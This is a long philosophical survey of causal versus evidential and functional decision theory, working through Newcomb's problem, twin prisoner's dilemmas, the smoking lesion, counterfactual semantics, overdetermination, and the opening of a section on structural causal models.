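# Causal and Acausal Reasoning in Decision Theory: Whether the Distinction Is Precise and What Causally Explains a Decision

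## What do causal and acausal reasoners disagree about?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires should choose among options. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she takes the option, then adds up the products. She picks the option with the highest total. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the rule, but they disagree about what "if she takes the option" means.

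According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an option by what causally depends on choosing it. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge it by how good the world is likely to be given that she chooses it. According to functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent rival, she should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. People often call the reasoning behind EDT and FDT acausal because it lets facts that a choice does not cause count for or against that choice.

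The three views agree about most everyday decisions. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She should study, because studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 if she studies and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 if she doesn't. By the principle of dominance, she should choose an option that is at least as good as the other in every possible state of the world and better in some. Not studying dominates studying in this sense, since it is better for her whether she passes or fails, but it would be silly to choose it for that reason when studying makes her so much more likely to pass.

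Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and independence can be probabilistic or causal. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning of the act would not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Passing the exam depends on studying in both ways, so the student's case does not distinguish the two camps. Schwarz says that each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

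### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle, invented by the physicist William Newcomb, in which one kind of independence holds without the other. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she cares only about the money. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing, and nothing she does now will change what is inside.

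| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an evidential reasoner the choice is a clue to the contents. The box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, does the sums, with dollars standing in for utility:

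- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A causal reasoner with the same beliefs holds that her choice has no influence on the contents of the box, so she uses the same probability α that it is empty whether she takes one box or both. One-boxing is then worth (1 − α) × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for any α. She can also conclude that two-boxing is better by dominance, without using probabilities.

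We can give α a value by taking an agent who is sure that she will two-box and who trusts the predictor's record. She should think the opaque box 99% likely to be empty, so the expected value of two-boxing is $11,000 by either method. The two methods give different values only for one-boxing, the option she is about to turn down, which has an expected value of $990,000 on the evidential calculation and $10,000 on the causal one.

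Evidential reasoning favors one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, because $1,000,000 is so much more than $1,000. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxing has an evidential value of R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an evidential value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates that the first is larger whenever R is above 0.5005. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller, the threshold would be 55%. Nozick presumed that we would all take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

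R also has to be the agent's own probability of being predicted correctly, which may differ from the predictor's success rate with other people. Neal discusses a game-show contestant whom the predictor asked only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all of her classmates take both boxes. She can therefore infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice is then no longer evidence about what the box contains, so an evidential reasoner in her position would take both boxes too.

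Each side tends to find its own answer obvious. Two-boxers imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wishes the agent well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. One-boxers point to the winnings, since people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that one-boxers were offered better boxes but chose badly from them. According to Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey took both boxes and 31.2% took one. David Lewis, a two-boxer and one of the founders of CDT, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

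### The twin and the lesion

Another common case is the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know they reason alike, but they cannot communicate, and neither choice influences the other. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

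The payoffs are the same as in the earlier table, with "twin cooperates" in place of "opaque box full". So Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. A causal reasoner defects, which leaves her $1,000 better off than cooperating would have, whatever the twin does. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because her cooperating is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates too.

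The likeness need not be perfect. In Schwarz's version, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. If a prisoner is 80% confident that the partner will make the same choice, the evidential expectation is 2.4 years in prison for silence and 4 for confession.

The twin case does the most to persuade Carlsmith (2021), in *Can You Control the Past?*, to give up CDT. Suppose the twins are perfect copies running on deterministic software with identical inputs, and a causal reasoner begins 99% sure that her copy will defect. She values cooperating at $10,000. Carlsmith objects that this is the wrong number, since a copy who cooperates is bound to get a million. A causal reasoner can reply that the $10,000 is her estimate of what cooperating would bring her, holding fixed whatever the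 other copy is in fact going to do, and not a forecast of what cooperators receive. But the copies cannot differ in this version, so if the other copy is in fact going to defect, her reply depends on what would happen in an impossible case.

The smoking lesion problem favors the other side. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Of the people with the lesion, 99% develop cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smoking dominates because it leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not she has the lesion, but it is also evidence that she has it.

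An evidential reasoner who takes the correlation at face value will therefore abstain if the probability of cancer is more than 0.001 higher given smoking than given abstaining. The margin is the same in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor accuracy of 0.5005 makes the probability of a full box 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. To most people, it seems a mistake to give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid evidence of cancer. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed her craving gets no further evidence from smoking.

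### Two readings of "if"

All of these sums share one form. Write A for an act, S for a state of the world, and u(A & S) for the utility of doing A when S holds, and add over a list of states of which exactly one obtains:

- Evidential: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)
- Causal: U(A) = Σ P(S // A) × u(A & S)

The two formulas differ only in whether they use P(S | A) or P(S // A). P(S | A) is ordinary conditional probability, P(S & A) divided by P(A), and measures how likely S is after learning that A. P(S // A), in Schwarz's notation, measures how likely S would be if A were done, where the agent imagines changing only what the act would influence.

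Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between what an act indicates and what it causes with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learns that she took the $1 should suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 with everything else as it was, she would just have been poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the corresponding contrast between an auspicious act, which is a sign of something good, and an efficacious one, which produces it.

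In a passage that Price quotes, Lewis traced the Newcomb dispute to the grammar of two sentences. One-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Both sentences can be true of the same agent at the same time, so no further fact about the boxes would settle which one she should act on.

Causal theorists give P(S // A) a definite value in several ways. Some use the probabilities of counterfactuals like the second sentence. Lewis used dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her options. Others use interventions, which set the act from outside in a causal diagram.

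### Two senses of "acausal"

An evidential reasoner is acausal because she gives causation no special role. A rise in a state's probability counts the same for her whether the act causes the state or is only a symptom of something else that does. The formula for V(A) contains no causal terms, so someone who lacked the concept of a cause could still use it.

A functional reasoner does require a relation of dependence, though it need not be causal. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both answer 7336 when given 6288 + 1048. Neither answer causes the other; they match because both machines compute the same sum. This is logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) describes the results of such computations as identical "for logical rather than causal reasons". If both calculators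 also happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other. A functional reasoner one-boxes because she thinks that the predictor's model of her performs the same computation she does, and she smokes because a lesion does not perform that computation.

| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| EDT | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
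| FDT | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

The right-hand column (where EDT has its simplest form, without the reply about cravings) is the reason to keep the two senses apart, which writers do not always do. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who is certain to throw a stone whenever he does, and says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw. Carlsmith speaks of "acausal control" over a copy, but distinguishes controlling what the copy does from changing it. Carlsmith's main argument rests on logical necessity, since perfect copies with identical inputs cannot differ. Carlsmith then extends the argument to copies with small errors, because a strong correlation will probably survive them. A functional reasoner would be interested in the necessity. The correlation is evidence, and an agent who acts on correlations as such has to explain why she should not also act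 on the one between smoking and cancer.

### Where a line might run

A precise distinction between causal and acausal reasoning could rest on the verdict an agent reaches, the quantity she computes, or the relation she relies on.

Verdicts are the easiest of these to observe, but they are a poor test of how someone reasons. An evidential reasoner takes both boxes, just as a causal reasoner does, if the predictor's accuracy is below 0.5005. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that she should also take both in the standard problem, once she has reflected on the beliefs and desires that produce her choice. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so the participant could not rule out being the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines whether the box is filled, Neal concludes that even a causal reasoner should take one box. If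 either argument is right, the number of boxes someone takes in the standard problem does not show which kind of reasoning they used.

The two reasoners more plausibly disagree about which quantity to maximize. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the evidential quantity as E(U | A = a) and the causal one as E(U(a)), and gives both a statistical meaning. For smoking, the first compares the average utility of people who smoke with that of people who do not. The second compares the average utility if everyone smoked with the average if nobody did. A common cause such as the lesion makes the two comparisons differ, which statisticians call confounding.

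Sjölander criticizes decision theorists for leaving key terms vague and for calling expectations subjective without separating an agent's model of the world from the world itself. The criticism is fair, and it matters for distinguishing causal from acausal reasoning, because an agent that tries to compute E(U(a)) from mistaken beliefs about what causes what can still be reasoning causally. There is also more than one causal formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main versions yield equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions, so any disagreement between them would arise in cases that don't.

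E(U(a)) is only as precise as the dependence relation used to calculate it, and causal theorists disagree about that relation. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow observes that the earliest versions of causal decision theory used counterfactuals and barely mentioned causation. Brian Hedden has proposed renaming it counterfactual decision theory for a related reason, but Gallow opposes the change. The boundary is also unclear on the acausal side, where Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else had the answer been different. On their account, the functional reasoner considers all the causal dependence that the causal reasoner does, along with other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

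### Explaining a decision and making one

Explaining a decision means looking back to its causes, such as the agent's beliefs, her habits, or a lesion in an artery, whereas making a decision means looking to what depends on it. Newcomb's predictor explains the agent's choice, or at least predicts it from its causes, and no one objects if the predictor uses every available correlation. The agent, however, has to make the choice. An evidential reasoner in effect reasons back from the act to its probable cause, then forward to that cause's other effects, and counts what she finds for or against the act. A causal reasoner can accept every step of that inference as a guide to what is true, but she denies that it gives her a reason to act.

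Still, the two jobs overlap, because an agent's thinking about what depends on her choice is one of the causes of that choice. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagines a deterministic computer world in which an agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. The program determines that the agent will walk to the fruit, but the agent does so by working out what would happen if it walked the other way. An explanation that left this out would miss why the agent did not walk off the cliff. Drescher thinks choosing is a computation of this kind, which, like adding up a column of figures, takes place even though its result was never open.

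Decision theorists also disagree about whether an agent can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still deciding has no degrees of belief about what she will do. He therefore rejected both EDT and James Joyce's version of CDT, which allows such beliefs. Joyce replied that a deliberator can have them, and that an agent who regards herself as free need not make them match her past behavior. He added that CDT can also do without them. EDT cannot do without them as easily, because it uses P(S | A), a fraction whose denominator is the probability of the agent's own act.

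## How do counterfactuals say what depends on a choice?

To use the causal formula, an agent needs a value for P(S // A), the probability that a state S would hold if she did A. Robert Stalnaker proposed one in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, building on his own account of counterfactuals. On that account, "if A were so, S would be so" is true if S holds in the nearest world where A holds, meaning the possible world that makes A true and is otherwise most like ours. Philosophers abbreviate the sentence as A □→ S. Stalnaker's suggestion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, was to weight each outcome by the agent's confidence in that whole sentence:

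- U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A & S)

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea into a theory. They start from the ordinary thought that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. They call U(A) the act's utility and the evidential V(A) its value.

The formula can be applied to an agent in Newcomb's problem who has not made up her mind and thinks herself equally likely to take one box or both. The predictor is right 99% of the time whichever she chooses, so she is 50% confident that the opaque box is full. The money is already there or it isn't, and her choice wouldn't move it. The counterfactual "if she took only the opaque box, it would be full" is therefore true if the box is full and false if it is empty, so she should be 50% confident in it. For the same reason, she should be 50%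 confident that the box would be full if she took both.

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, as in the earlier causal calculation.

The evidential reasoner's 99% also appears in this framework. If the agent takes one box, then "if I took one box, it would be full" is true exactly when the box is full. So conditional on taking one box, she should be 99% confident of that sentence. In general, P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A). Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sees a problem in this, because once an agent learns what she has done, her credences in counterfactuals about that act become equal to the evidential probabilities. The causal verdict therefore depends on using the credences she has while the choice is still open. A causal theorist needs to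 explain why the agent should use those, given that she can foresee how each choice would shift them.

### When nothing settles what would happen

Stalnaker's formula also assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Gallow describes what goes wrong when there is no such fact. For $100, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land if you took the bet, so neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Your confidence in each sentence is then zero, so the formula gives the bet an expected utility of zero and permits you to take it.

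Brian Skyrms avoided the difficulty by separating what the agent can influence from what she cannot. Let K be a full specification of the factors outside her influence, and C a specification of factors within it:

- U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K & A) × u(C & K & A)]

The sum in brackets is the act's expected utility if K is true, and the outer sum averages this over the possibilities for K. If K includes the fact that the coin is fair, the bet is worth −$99.50, as it should be. In Newcomb's problem, K includes the contents of the opaque box. The formula weights each K by P(K) rather than P(K | A), so any evidence the act provides about the contents doesn't affect the result.

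Lewis's formula is shorter because he packed more into K, which for him is a dependency hypothesis:

- U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. One gives what each option would pay if the opaque box is full, and the other gives what each would pay if it is empty. Lewis proposed that every dependency hypothesis is a set of counterfactuals about chances, one for each option, such as "if she took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half". He was more tentative about this than about the formula. Gallow thinks Lewis was worried that even the chances might sometimes be unsettled.

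James Joyce was sure that they sometimes are. Suppose that you had one more child than you ever actually do, and ask for the chance that she would grow up to be a dentist. Joyce says that this question has no answer. He and Jordan Howard Sobel therefore used a more general method called imaging. To image on an act, the agent takes each possible world in turn and moves its probability to the world, or spreads it over the worlds, that might have been actual if she had done the act. Conditioning on an act works differently, since it discards the worlds where she does something else and scales up the rest. For the undecided agent in Newcomb's problem, the two procedures give these results:

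| | Her credence now | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 49.5% | 99% | 50% |
| One box, empty | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| Both boxes, full | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Both boxes, empty | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row makes the difference. Conditioning discards the 49.5%, whereas imaging transfers it to the world where she takes one box and finds it empty. If P^A stands for her probabilities after imaging on A, and V(W) for how good a world W is, then the expected utility of the act is:

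- U(A) = Σ P^A(W) × V(W)

Gallow shows that, under some background assumptions, Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas extend Stalnaker's, and imaging extends theirs. All four agree when it is settled what each option would lead to, as in Newcomb's problem.

### Counterfactuals that change the past

Each of these formulas favors two-boxing only if the contents of the box would be the same whatever the agent did. In ordinary English, "would" does not always have that reading. Lewis (1979) borrows an example in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* about two men, Jim and Jack, who quarreled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

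Lewis thought that either conclusion can be true in the right conversation, because counterfactuals are vague and context settles what they mean. On the standard reading, the past stays as it was and Jim somehow overcomes his pride. On the other reading, the past differs in whatever way the different present requires. Lewis called a counterfactual that needs this second reading "back-tracking", and people often signal it by saying "would have to have been".

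Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains a similar clash by what each speaker holds fixed. One person, holding fixed that there is no safety net, warns a man standing somewhere high that he would die if he jumped. The man instead holds fixed that he has no death wish, and replies that because he has none, there would be a net if he jumped.

The same clash arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect and an agent took both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow thinks many of us can hear two counterfactuals about her as true. The first, a backtracking counterfactual, is that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have won $1,000,000. The second is that if she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected her to take both, so she would have won nothing. If we use backtracking counterfactuals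 in Gibbard and Harper's formula, an agent who is certain that the predictor is perfect is also certain that the opaque box would be full if she took one box and empty if she took both. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

Using probabilities of counterfactuals does not by itself make a theory causal. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writes that two-boxers distinguish normal counterfactuals from backtracking ones and are persuaded only by the normal kind. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues against Gibbard and Harper that counterfactuals sometimes fail to track the relevant causal relations, and that on one plausible interpretation their theory agrees with EDT. Gibbard and Harper can reply, as *Two-boxing is irrational* allows, that they may stipulate which conditional they mean regardless of what English permits, but they still have to say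 which one it is.

### Which worlds are close?

The simplest stipulation is to keep the past as it was until just before the act, make the act happen, and have later events follow the laws of nature. Lewis thought this gives the right answers in most everyday cases. He rejected it as a general analysis because it doesn't cover suppositions about no particular time, such as kangaroos having no tails. It also rules out time travel and other exotic dependence on the future by definition. He wanted the fixity of the past to follow from a more general account of which worlds resemble ours.

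Lewis's example is a version of history in which President Nixon never presses the nuclear button. The laws are deterministic, so any two worlds that obey them and match at one moment match at all times. The button works, and nobody could stop an attack once it began, so it is true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Kit Fine had objected that Lewis's approach makes this conditional false, since a world where the signal fails and no missile flies looks far more like the original than a world in ruins.

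Lewis compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. In the first, history is exactly the same until shortly before he presses it, when a few extra neurons fire in his brain, in breach of the original laws. Lewis called this a small miracle. A nuclear holocaust follows. In the second, no law is broken, but the whole past has to be different. In the third, a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. This prevents the holocaust, but Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and the wire is slightly warm. In the fourth, an enormous miracle removes every trace, and from then on everything is as if Nixon had never touched the button.

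We believe in the holocaust counterfactual, so the world with the single small miracle has to count as closest. Lewis got this result by ranking four considerations in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, varied and widespread breaches of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate matches, even in matters people care about greatly.

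The first consideration rules out the world with the cover-up, and the second rules out the lawful world. The third rules out the world where the signal vanishes, because its extra miracle produces only an approximate match.

The list doesn't mention past or future. According to Lewis, the asymmetry comes from the worlds themselves. A small miracle can make two histories diverge, but making them converge again takes a huge one, because an event leaves so many scattered traces. He accepted that the asymmetry would disappear in a world containing a single atom. He also allowed the last moments before an act to differ from what actually happened, since a match lying a foot from its box has to cross that gap before it can be struck.

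In Newcomb's problem, the predictor finished work well before those last moments. Suppose an agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. In the closest world where she takes only the opaque box, her neurons fire a little differently just before she reaches for it, and the box is still empty. A world where the predictor foresaw that choice would have to differ from the actual world over a longer stretch of history, which makes it less close than a world with one mistaken prediction. So the ranking supports the counterfactuals that two-boxers rely on.

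Adam Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) that for many ordinary irreversible processes, Lewis's analysis does not make the past independent of the present. If Elga is right, the ranking does not reliably pick out the reading that the causal theory needs. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that under deterministic laws, a different choice would require either a broken law or a different distant past, and that several authors have used this to build counterexamples to CDT.

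### Why deliberate with the past held fixed?

Even a flawless ranking would describe only one way of using counterfactuals, and an agent could still ask why she should choose by it. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argues that in Newcomb's problem she should instead use the backtracking reading, which counts worlds where the predictor is right as closer than worlds where the predictor is wrong. She is nearly certain that she will either take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000. The standard reading also gives weight to the other two outcomes, in which she takes one box and gets nothing or takes both and gets $1,001,000. Horgan thinks she should compare the outcomes she seriously expects from the two choices.

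But backtracking leads to terrible decisions in other cases. In *An argument against some causal decision theories*, Schwarz imagines someone who wants to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining. It is raining heavily. Since he goes out only in dry weather, there is a sense in which it would not be raining if he went for a walk. If he put that counterfactual into Gibbard and Harper's formula, he would set off into the rain expecting to stay dry. Jim would make the same kind of mistake if he asked Jack for help because he reasoned that there would then have been no quarrel. Lewis says that Jim loses nothing by being too proud to ask, because Jack would only turn him down.

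But Jim knows about the quarrel, and the walker can see the rain. An evidential reasoner would also stay indoors, because planning a walk does not make her doubt the rain she sees. These cases show that we should hold fixed the parts of the past that we know. Horgan's agent does not know what is in the box, so Horgan can consistently accept the causal theorist's advice about the rain and reject it about the box. The argument for two-boxing requires holding the past fixed even where the agent does not know what it was. The contents of the box are as settled as the weather, as two-boxers say, and Horgan can accept this. The dispute is over whether the agent should reason from a settled fact that she does not know.

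Lewis hoped to explain, without appealing to causes, why the past seems settled. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he sets out an order of explanation. The arrangement of local facts determines the laws, the laws and facts determine which worlds are similar, similarity determines which counterfactuals are true, and counterfactual dependence between events determines what causes what. His ranking of worlds by similarity fits this order because it mentions only laws and matching facts. He also proposed that the contrast between an open future and a fixed past is just the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence, in that the future would be different if we acted differently but the past would be the same.

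If the proposal works, it defines causal reasoning without presupposing causation. But it gives someone who doubts that the standard reading is right for Newcomb's problem no new reason to use that reading. Lewis chose his ranking because it yields the counterfactuals we already accept in ordinary contexts, and he said that other contexts call for other rankings. On his account, the fixity of the past consists in what the standard reading makes true, so it cannot independently support that reading.

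Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016) offers a more practical reason. Pete Carroll, the coach of the Seattle Seahawks, lost the 2015 Super Bowl after calling a pass that the other team intercepted. Watching the tape, he might wonder what would have happened if he had called a run. If he holds the circumstances of the choice fixed, he learns something he can use when similar circumstances come up again. Working out how the game would have had to go earlier for him to call a run would not help him coach.

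This explains why a coach should not backtrack, but not what counts as part of the circumstances. If the circumstances include the hidden contents of the box, holding them fixed favors taking both boxes. If they include only what a participant can observe, the tape of earlier Newcomb games shows one-boxers leaving with a million and two-boxers with a thousand in the same circumstances. Stern counts only differences that are causally downstream of the choice, which means relying on causation again.

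Stern also reports James Woodward's complaint that it is unclear why anyone would or should judge similarity by Lewis's criteria. Woodward and others have given up Lewis's attempt to explain causation through counterfactuals. They take causal relations as given and ask what would follow from an intervention on the act. Skyrms had already stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the agent does not causally influence, and Gallow defines causal counterfactuals the same way. On these accounts, the distinction between causal and acausal reasoning is only as precise as the notion of causal influence they assume.

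### The backup assassin

If the theory relies on counterfactuals, is it about causation at all? Suppose an assassin wants a man dead and values his death at 100, however he dies. Poisoning his coffee takes effort, which she values at −1. If she does not kill him, a backup certainly will. If she poisons the coffee, she causes his death, but he would have died anyway.

Stalnaker's formula gives 100 − 1 = 99 for poisoning the coffee and 100 for holding back, and the other causal formulas agree. Holding back seems right for someone with her aims, since the poisoning would gain her nothing. Yet people often summarize CDT as the view that one should do whatever will cause the best results, and poisoning the coffee is the option that most plainly causes the result she wants.

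Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory*, tests a theory that takes the summary literally. It weights each outcome by the probability that the act causes it:

- U(A) = Σ P(A causes O) × u(A & O)

The verdict then depends on how the backup works. If the backup acts only on a signal that the assassin is refraining, one can say that the signal also causes the death, and her two options are equal except for the effort. Céspedes gives a clearer problem case, in which the second cause needs no signal. Suzy and Billy both plan to throw stones at a bottle, and their stones would hit it together. Suzy cares only that it breaks. It will break whether or not she throws, so she has no reason to prefer either option, and the two are equal under both CDT and EDT. Under the literal theory, she should throw, because throwing would cause the bottle to break and standing still would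 not.

Céspedes adds a case in which this advice does harm. Suzy has been throwing badly and Billy well, and Billy will throw only if she doesn't, so she should let him throw. Under the literal theory, she should still throw, because her throwing has some chance of causing the breaking and her not throwing has less. Céspedes concludes that traditional causal decision theory does not rest on our intuitive concept of causation.

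Christopher Hitchcock draws a different conclusion from such cases. Philosophers call the relation between a particular poisoning and a particular death token causation or actual causation. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) introduces it as the relation we report when we say what an assassin's act caused. We need it when we look back and ask who killed the man. In a later paper on the "cause" in causal decision theory, which Gallow quotes, Hitchcock argues that the theory uses a different relation, which Lewis called causal dependence. An event depends on an agent's act in this sense if it would have been more likely to happen had she acted one way than had she acted another. The death does not depend on the poisoning in this sense, so a deliberating assassin can ignore the fact that she would be its cause. Hitchcock still regards dependence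 as a causal relation. He had already denied, in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), that any single relation deserves to be called the causal one.

Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, accepts the advice in these cases but cites them as reasons to rename the theory. Hedden holds that an agent should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely if she performed it, and regards this as a different and better theory than one about causing good results. The two theories differ in cases of overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, and constitution, where an act amounts to something the agent wants instead of causing it. For example, someone who enjoys walking does not cause herself to go for a walk by going for one. Hedden's remaining cases involve deterministic laws.

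Gallow replies that Hedden has misidentified the causal relation that CDT is named after. Gallow distinguishes token causation, as when a throw causes a window to break, from influence, as when whether we catch the bus affects when we arrive. He ties token causation to responsibility and influence to control. If you throw a stone through a window that another stone was about to break, you are to blame for the damage, but you had no control over whether the window broke. On this view, CDT is the theory that agents should attend to what they can control. Skyrms and Lewis sometimes described their theories in terms of good effects, which Gallow considers an easy slip to make before philosophers had carefully separated the two relations.

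Gallow also thinks that CDT handles constitution as it stands, because its formulas assign utility to an act together with a state. Someone can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home, and either way she has an equal chance of cake or jello for dessert. She values the walk and the cake at 2 each, and sitting at home and the jello at 0. Lewis's formula gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 for walking and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for sitting at home, so it includes the value of the walk even though the walk is not an effect of the choice.

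Gallow has the stronger argument about the name, and the disagreement about what to do is small. Lewis and Joyce had also kept the word "causal" partly to include colleagues who would analyze influence differently, for instance through objective chances. But Gallow's defense creates a problem for anyone who wants to define causal reasoning. He says that if he came to believe that the laws of nature varied with his choice, on the causal reading of the counterfactual, he would conclude that he influenced the laws. On his view, therefore, neither influence nor causal counterfactuals can serve as an independent test of the other.

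Sobel tried to make the theory more causal by writing the restriction into the conditional, an approach Schwarz examines in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*. Sobel's conditional from A to B is true only if either B is true and would remain true if A were done, or B is false but would come about as a causal consequence of A. The expected utility of an act is then the sum of the values of possible worlds, each weighted by the agent's confidence in the conditional from the act to that world.

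A whole world includes its past, but no act causes the past. Taken strictly, then, the conditional from an act to a world is true only if the agent actually does the act and the world is actual. The formula therefore multiplies each option's value by the probability that she will choose it. Suppose she can have either $0.50 or $1.00 and is 90% sure that she will take the $0.50. The smaller sum scores 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 and the larger 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.10, so by this theory she should take the smaller.

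Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant anything so strange, and supposes Sobel counted many whole worlds as consequences of ordinary acts. But if the restriction excludes even one world that the agent thinks might result from the act, the weights add up to less than 1, which moves the act's expected utility toward zero. An agent who cares only about doing A, and gives every world where she does it a value of 1, would then have to give A an expected utility below 1. If the restriction excludes no worlds, Sobel's theory is the same as Stalnaker's and Gibbard and Harper's.

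## How do causal graphs define the effect of a choice?

Lewis hoped to explain causation through counterfactuals. People who work with causal models instead start by writing down what depends directly on what, and use that to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently. The field goes back to the statistics of the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote one of its two most influential books, and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines wrote the other.

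The basic tool is the structural equation, which has an effect on its left-hand side and the direct causes of that effect on its right. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill:

- Gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- Flame = gas level × igniter pressed
- Meat cooked = flame × meat on grill

The variables for the connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). We draw the causal graph by putting an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left.

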